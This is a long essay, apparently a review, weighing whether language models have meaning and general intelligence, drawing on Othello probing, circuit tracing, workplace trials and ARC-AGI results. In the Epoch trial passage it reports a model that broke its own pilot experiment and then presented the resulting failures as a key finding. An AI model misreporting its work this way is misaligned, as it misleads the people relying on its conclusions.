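Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the view that language models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on other people's meanings and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. The difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. To show that a new sentence can still inherit its meaning, they describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words come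 from human writers and the program preserves the grammar. If a program instead printed random words and produced the Shakespeare sentence by luck, its output would have no more meaning than sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence.

On this account, a language model's sentences are meaningful because the model responds to the intelligibility of its training text. It produces intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish after training on gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model could learn from a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. Its weights and output would be the same, so they conclude that it isn't responding to intelligibility. But speakers of that language would understand each other. Their text would be as intelligible as ours, so the example doesn't test whether the model responds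 to intelligibility. If words get their meaning from their history, the same sentence could mean different things when produced by two identical models.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a harder problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody in the training data had used it for Robespierre, the model can't have inherited the reference. In their other example, a model draws a new picture from keyboard characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

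If the model has no intentions, someone else's may give the new names their meaning. These could be the intentions of the people who rated its answers in training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could do the same task. They could also be the designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* supports this option with the example of a bank's email addressed to "SAMUEL", sent to an account that a father and son of that name share. No employee was thinking of either man, yet the name refers to one of them because of how people set up the bank's system. Similarly, a chatbot's designers intend it to produce true and relevant sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built an identical one to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd for only the chatbot's text to mean anything.

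Appealing to the user's intentions raises a similar problem, because a random process might happen to produce the same prompt, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think the library view's best option is to appeal to the reader, but a theory that lets readers create meaning has trouble excluding the frog.

They suggest that the model may have intentions after all. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be accurate, cover many situations and be easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because it gives no independent way to predict when the apple will want to. Saying that someone wants coffee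 is a much better one. Attributing intentions to ELIZA also fails, since a table of stock replies explains both its successes and its mistakes. Attributing them to a modern model may explain its behaviour well, and if so, the new name refers to Robespierre because the model intended it to.

Those who reject interpretationism, as Searle did, can reply that "Marion Starlight" is just a label for a description, and that readers work out who fits it. This reply is less convincing for the picture, where the model has to use names consistently for things it has just made. The argument doesn't prove that models have intentions, but it is a real problem for the library view.

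### Finding the board in an Othello model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model has any beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. This is partly a claim about what goes on inside the model, and experiments can test it. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player needs to know what is on the board.

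The researchers first trained a small GPT model on about 20 million games, written as lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The games came from a program that chose legal moves at random. Nobody gave the model the rules or told it that there was a board. It learned to predict a legal next move more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, it did almost as well on those games, so it hadn't simply memorized what it saw.

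The researchers then tested whether the model represented the board internally. They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's internal activity partway through a game. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified roughly a quarter of them when trained on a network with random weights.

The researchers then altered the model's internal representation of the board by choosing a square and adjusting the model's activity until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the model was using this representation, its predictions should now fit the altered board, and they did. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 illegal or missing moves before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could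 reach, which could not have appeared in training.

This last step is more important than the probe. A probe is a trained program, and a powerful one may compute the board from traces of the earlier moves even if the model never does. Even the probe on the random network got about three-quarters of the squares right. The changed predictions show that the model itself was using the board. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues strengthened the result by finding that a much simpler probe could read the board if it classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This suggests that the model was tracking the board relative to the player about to move.

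The experiment refutes the general claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. It doesn't completely refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that a structure never determines what it is about. For example, an electronic circuit can follow the logical rules for "and" without having the concept of "and", because its ones and zeros could equally stand for lights that are on or off. The 64 squares inside the Othello model could likewise stand for 64 lamps. A theory that meaning consists only of relations among concepts has no good answer to this, but a theory can also take into account the history of the symbols. The model's internal board has the structure of an Othello board because of moves in Othello games, not because of lamps.

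### Shared concepts and planned rhymes

Ordinary language models are much larger than the Othello model, and nobody can list in advance everything they might represent. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Keller and Eisenmann describe a method called circuit tracing, which looks instead for features. Each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that matches one concept. Researchers label the features, graph which ones feed into which as the model answers a prompt, and then strengthen or weaken some of them to check the graph.

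In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, its output changed to "Sacramento".

They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features were specific to each language, but the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with ones for synonyms, the model gave a word like "little" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with ones for heat, it gave the word for "cold". So at least part of the computation is shared across languages. This counts against the idea that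 a model has only learned which words go together, because a French word and its Chinese equivalent rarely appear together. The result doesn't show that the shared features mean "small" in the way a person's concept does.

The rhyming experiment tested whether a model that writes one token at a time plans further ahead. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word. The planned word therefore shaped the words before it. Newport's description of a system that "just cranks out words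 one at a time" is accurate about the output but misleading about the computation behind it.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only part of what the model does. The graphs can't be used to measure how often models plan or how much of their knowledge is shared across languages. They do show that both happen, which counts against a total denial.

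### What text leaves out

Models don't always use the information they carry. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a 2024 study in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell true statements from false ones, using activity in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The probe was right 94% of the time on clear-cut cases. In later layers the information was harder to read or had disappeared, and a model can give a false answer even when its middle layers contain information that the answer is false. This is a problem for anyone who treats a successful probe as proof of understanding or every false answer as proof of ignorance.

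The other objection is that words have to connect with perception somewhere. Cappelen and Dever quote Shannon Vallor, who uses whiskey as an example. A text-trained model has processed more sentences about whiskey than any person has, but anything about whiskey that doesn't show up in the links between sentences is "inaccessible to it".

A 2023 test shows what such a gap can look like. A character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the character would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to account for the fact that the character could see the popcorn. In 2025, Pi and colleagues traced many of these errors to gaps in models' knowledge of the world, including what one can see through a transparent bag. Spelling this out in words fixed many of the mistakes, so text could supply some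 of the knowledge that a child would have from experience.

Some defenders of AI point to people who lack a sense. In 2021, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, drew on Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for having concepts. Bender (2026) objects that he cannot show that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanizes Deafblind people. This objection doesn't refute his narrower point about concepts, but Keller could touch, smell and taste, so her case can't show that a system could have concepts without any senses.

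The objection also applies less and less to the models people use. Many of the most powerful ones now process images and audio as well as text, by turning them into tokens too. A model that has learned from captioned photographs can find the coconut in a picture, which is the kind of test the octopus could not pass. Some models are also trained on actions. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots at work. It outputs a robot's movements as tokens, and it could follow instructions about objects that were not in its robot training data. For such a system, "pick up the apple" is connected both to what apples look like and to what the robot's arm does.

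Searle considered a version of his Chinese room with cameras and mechanical limbs, and argued that the camera would only pass him more symbols he didn't understand. But that objection seems to apply equally to nerve signals from the eye. Cappelen and Dever similarly say that our own contact with the world passes through our sense organs. Giving a system images and the ability to act therefore answers Bender and Koller better than it answers Searle, who would have denied that any program could understand, whatever its inputs.

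Captioned photographs and robots don't completely answer Bender and Koller. A captioned photograph doesn't replace joint attention with a parent, and robots don't yet have anything like a child's range of experience. Software agents, however, have very direct contact with some of the things they write about. When an agent opens a file, changes it and runs it to see what happens, nobody needs to explain how the file's name connects to the file. The taste of whiskey is a harder case because a camera can't capture it, although people who have never drunk whiskey manage to talk about it.

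## Breadth across subjects and kinds of work

Before language models, nearly every successful AI system did one job. Researchers called such systems narrow and contrasted them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of what people do with their minds. The usual example was a chess program, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't play draughts or translate a letter. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula its designers had tuned for chess.

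Chess was a good example of narrow ability in a machine because people had long thought it took intelligence. A person who plays chess well can usually also hold a conversation and learn another game, so their skill is evidence of wider ability, whereas Deep Blue's skill was evidence only that it could play chess. Critics of AI still use this example to argue that a machine's high score on a test doesn't show wider ability.

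The lesson is harder to apply to a language model, because the same model can draft a contract, write software, translate a letter and answer questions about biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology, finance, chip design and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was already general-purpose, though later computers were far faster and more reliable.

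In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several very different jobs. From one prompt, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, reading the code of two apps to work out how to control the keys. It screened 22 business ideas, chose one and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to build a first version of the service. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. These are one user's trials, but a narrow system could not have attempted any two of them.

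A critic could reply that the model is only a bundle of narrow skills, each learned from text about its own field. Two things count against this: the keyboard job combined programming, detective work and game design, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was found to use some of the same internal features in English, French and Chinese. But a large enough bundle could still cover a lot of work, and its limits would show up mainly on tasks unlike anything in training, which need separate tests.

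### The case in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This requires breadth, meaning abilities across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth, meaning strong and not just superficial performance in those areas. They set no exact threshold, but they think we can judge systems against clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it.

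Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Few people ever reach this third level, so Chen and colleagues don't think general intelligence requires it. They hold that leading models had reached the first two levels, and AI has since made mathematical discoveries that bear on the third.

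They also list four things that general intelligence doesn't require. It doesn't have to be perfect, because even experts have gaps in their own subjects, or universal, because no person can do every cognitive task. It also doesn't have to work the way a human mind does or exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence.

These "Not Needed" replies are good, since a standard that no human meets can't be the standard for human-level intelligence. But they only remove bad reasons for denying that AI has it. The positive case rests on the principle that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We credit other people with intelligence based on their conversation and problem solving, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues say the same evidence should count for AI.

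### What performance can show

Most of the published criticism targets that principle. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a version of Ned Block's objection that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin also denies that it is biased to trust the same behaviour more in a person than in a machine. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery store is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been making convincing fakes.

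Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition is circular if a "cognitive" task means one that requires intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad to separate intelligence from a simulation of it, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or science follows from that capacity but isn't the same thing, so better performance would not prove that an AI system is intelligent. He compares AI to stage magicians, who can keep improving their tricks without ever doing real magic because their methods are of the wrong kind.

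The comparison with magicians works only if somebody knows how the trick is done. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, as saying of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Feser would answer that the details don't matter, because computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. This repeats Searle's argument and faces the same objections. Maudlin makes a stronger point, that what we know about a system's origins should affect how much we infer from its behaviour. But researchers can also look inside a system, and those who examined the Othello model found a working representation of the board, which a mere list of replies would not contain.

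In any case, neither critic gives a reason to deny breadth. A table that answered every question would be unintelligent and extremely broad. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate the two ideas. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

generality of M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is how often each kind of task comes up. Many people use "intelligence" to mean a hidden property that is supposed to explain those scores. Dhar and colleagues think that evaluation can do without it. Inferring a hidden property from performance is risky, but breadth in their sense requires no such inference because it is performance itself. Sampling is still a risk, since a good average on one range of tasks is weak evidence of performance on a very different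 range.

*Turing cycles*, a short reply to the comment, questions whether "human-level intelligence" refers to one thing. It describes a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have human-level intelligence in one sense and not in another. This is a fair criticism of the comment's headline, but it doesn't support the claim that AI has no breadth, since a system can have many of these abilities without having all of them.

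### Ten abilities and one average

One way to measure general ability is to score its parts separately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a psychological theory of human intelligence, they list ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

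A total score of this kind can hide a zero on one ability. Suppose one model scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on storing memories, while another scores 9 on all ten. Both total 90%. The first model might do better at a job that lasts an afternoon, but in a year-long job somebody would have to brief it every morning on the client, the project and the mistakes it made the day before.

One remedy is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives the geometric mean. The even model still gets 9 out of 10, but the forgetful one gets 0 because one of its scores is 0. That goes too far in the other direction. Some people with amnesia can't form lasting new memories but can still talk, reason and use what they learned before their injury. A score of zero would imply that they had no general ability. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with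 such deficits and doubts that these rule out general intelligence.

An average can also hide which tasks a system fails within a single subject. Dhar and colleagues therefore look at how success changes with difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves, and suppose that tasks are spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 4. A steady system solves everything up to 2 and nothing harder. A scattered system solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but only the steady one can be trusted with an easy task. Dhar and colleagues measure the spread as

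S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks solved, and take 1/S as a measure of generality. S² comes to 2/3 for the steady system and 8/3 for the scattered one, so the steady system counts as twice as general. The formula needs careful handling, because a system that solved every task up to 4 would have an S² of 16/3 and count as the least general of the three. It makes sense only for comparing systems with the same overall ability.

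Language models are usually closer to the scattered system, at least if we rank tasks by how hard people find them. A model may solve a difficult mathematics problem and then produce a chart too poor to publish. But people would look scattered too if we ranked tasks by how hard computers find them, since people recognize a friend's face instantly but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers.

### Work that an employer would accept

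Tests of separate abilities don't measure how well a model combines them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried to measure this by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the staff would apply the same requirements to a human employee, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

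*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one, the analysis of a data centre.

Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model is 65% of the way to doing the job. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Most of the work in such an experiment may be fine, but the conclusion can't be relied on unless somebody catches the mistake.

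No model passed any task, but Epoch had already dropped one from the trial, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch partly automated that task in its daily work. If researchers keep removing the tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing the rest. The trial is good evidence that these models can't replace Epoch's staff, but it is also evidence of breadth, since the same models met most of the requirements across design, data analysis and research.

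AI agents do worse on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, consists of 240 real projects in areas such as architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human graders compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had better harnesses, the software around the models, which may account for some of the improvement.

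Fable 5 therefore failed to match the professional on about five projects in six. That is a serious limit for anyone who hoped to use it for this work, but it isn't evidence of narrowness, because few individual freelancers could match the professionals on one project in six across architecture, audio and web apps. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

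### Uneven ability

One objection is that a system with such odd gaps in its abilities isn't really general. The gaps are real and differ between models. GPT-6.2 Astra came top on GDPx but was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Someone who used only one of these tests to choose a model might choose badly for the kind of work the other test covers.

This argument would also deny breadth to human experts, though, since they are uneven as well. A brilliant lawyer may be hopeless at biology. To show that models lack breadth altogether, critics would have to show that they are superficial in all but a few fields, and the results on GDPx, Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects don't fit that.

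Poor judgement of one's own work is a weakness that turns up in every field, which makes it more worrying than a gap in one of them. Mollick found that Fable's first version of the Auden course, a fifteen-week website with tests, was accurate but joyless. Its next attempt was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of having it pointed out, but never found one by itself. Hong similarly found that models tended to rely on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakness limits how well a model can do almost any open-ended task. It restricts the depth that Chen and colleagues require more than it restricts the breadth.

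### Memory and learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so its thousandth day at work can be much like its first. Chen and colleagues answer a related complaint, that models need far more data than children do, with the example of two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach mastery and the other took one. This is a good reply to the objection that models learn slowly, but it doesn't address the objection that they stop learning, since both chess masters can still learn from their next game.

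The fact that no human can do everything doesn't excuse a model's lack of lasting memory, because nearly every healthy adult can remember last week's meeting. That argument applies to abilities that plenty of intelligent people also lack, such as knowing a particular language or trade. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes tasks like remembering a meeting, a model without lasting memory falls short of the definition in a way that no ordinary person does.

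The notes that a harness saves supply part of what is missing. They work well for facts, such as a client's address or the cause of an old error, but less well for skills that people find hard to write down.

Epoch AI tests learning from practice with a board game called Earthborne Rangers. A model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. Epoch's original analysis was titled "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice". Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched top players. Any claim that models can't play such a game well is now out of date, but these scores don't settle whether models improve with practice, because a model could score high if it was already good in its first game.

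Weak memory therefore limits breadth by restricting how long a job can last and how much a model can learn on the job, but it doesn't show that a model can't handle law, biology and programming in the same afternoon.

### Having no body

Chen and colleagues think the demand for a body is a bias people apply only to AI. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. The Hawking example is weak because, as Will Conner notes in the discussion at Daily Nous, Hawking had a body and acted in the world with technological help. The alien is a better example, but it may show only that a being without a body could be intelligent, not that its intelligence would be general.

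Daniel Story, another philosopher in the same discussion, points out an inconsistency in the argument. The comment defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then calls it biased to count tasks that involve moving a body. If motor control is a cognitive ability, the radio alien lacks one of the abilities that the definition counts. Chen and colleagues could reply that it isn't one, but then they would have to explain which tasks count as cognitive. Mollick avoids the problem with a more modest definition of AGI, which requires a system to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 only "almost" meets that standard.

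Conner suggests a better reason for wanting a body, which is that general intelligence may require a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. If so, a body is only one way to get that feedback. A software agent gets it from the programs it runs, though that world is much smaller than the one a toddler explores. Without a robot, the agent still can't mend a boiler or hold a frightened patient's hand. That excludes a large part of human work, nearly all of it physical or done face to face.

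## Breadth as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

A system could do well at hundreds of kinds of work because its developers had trained it on all of them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised this worry before chatbots became popular. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score is then poor evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task.

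To become good at chess, a person needs a general ability to learn. Deep Blue's programmers had that ability, but the program got only the resulting skill at chess. Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in acquiring skills rather than having them, so skill at a particular task, however hard, can't demonstrate it.

Critics of AI have a better argument against breadth than a list of tasks that models fail. They can argue that real breadth requires the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, and that AI systems lack this ability. Chollet proposed a way to measure it so that researchers could find out whether machines have it, and he didn't claim that they never could.

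### Chollet's definition

In plain words, intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Chollet calls the knowledge a system starts with its priors. If two systems start with the same priors and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In outline, the formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

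Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much we value solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such courses, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.

The fraction is the important part. P is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start, and E measures the relevant new information it received in training. GD, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the solution still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets the training examples right.

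Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems learn a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The other needs 0.7 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75, so it counts as half as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled. A system that already contained the whole solution would score zero, because its GD would be zero. Irrelevant knowledge barely affects the score, so a language model trained on a whole library is marked down only for what the library contained about the task.

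Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. The formula is a guide to designing tests. Chollet also says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it, which is enough for the question of breadth.

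### A grid puzzle

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models receive the colours as numbers. The following puzzle is invented and much smaller than most real ones, which can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. In it, 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green, 5 is grey and 8 is light blue.

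```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 3     0 0 0      5 5 5
0 5 0  →  0 2 0      5 5 0  →  3 3 0      0 0 0  →  ?
0 5 5     0 2 2      0 5 0     0 3 0      0 8 0
```

In each pair, the grey shape takes the colour of the single coloured cell, and that cell then disappears. The answer is therefore a row of three 8s at the top, with everything else 0. The first example also fits two other rules, that grey turns red or that the grey shape takes the colour of the top left corner, but the second example rules out both.

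The puzzles assume only what Chollet thinks people know from birth or soon after: that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by remembering an old answer.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from the second. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition.

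Language models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles but not on the test puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reported a winning competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on puzzles the organizers had kept secret.

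### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning consists of or what any key does, so it has to find out by trying things.

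Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and in later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier. The designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games and used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. For each level,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

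A model's score on each level is the human number of actions divided by the model's, squared. If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores close to zero. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or about 67%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

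The foundation correctly says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that everyone who tried a game finished it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The human figure for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

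### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and programming. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%.

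OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own way of managing a long conversation. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that later models did even better.

| Model | When (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
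| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra with the adapter took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

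The foundation announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the largest models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems cannot learn unfamiliar tasks at all. The dispute is now about how much the model contributed to the results and how unfamiliar the games were.

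### What the model can remember between moves

With the Standard harness, the model preserves information by writing it in visible notes, which the harness carries forward to later moves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter condenses it, which is called compaction.

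OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

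In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) argues against crediting the model. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also objects to the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

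The adapter contains no advice on how to play these games, so the gap between the two harnesses shows how much memory matters in them. Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra was tested on in September. Most of the difference between their results must therefore come from the model. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Someone who lost their train of thought after every move would play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn games.

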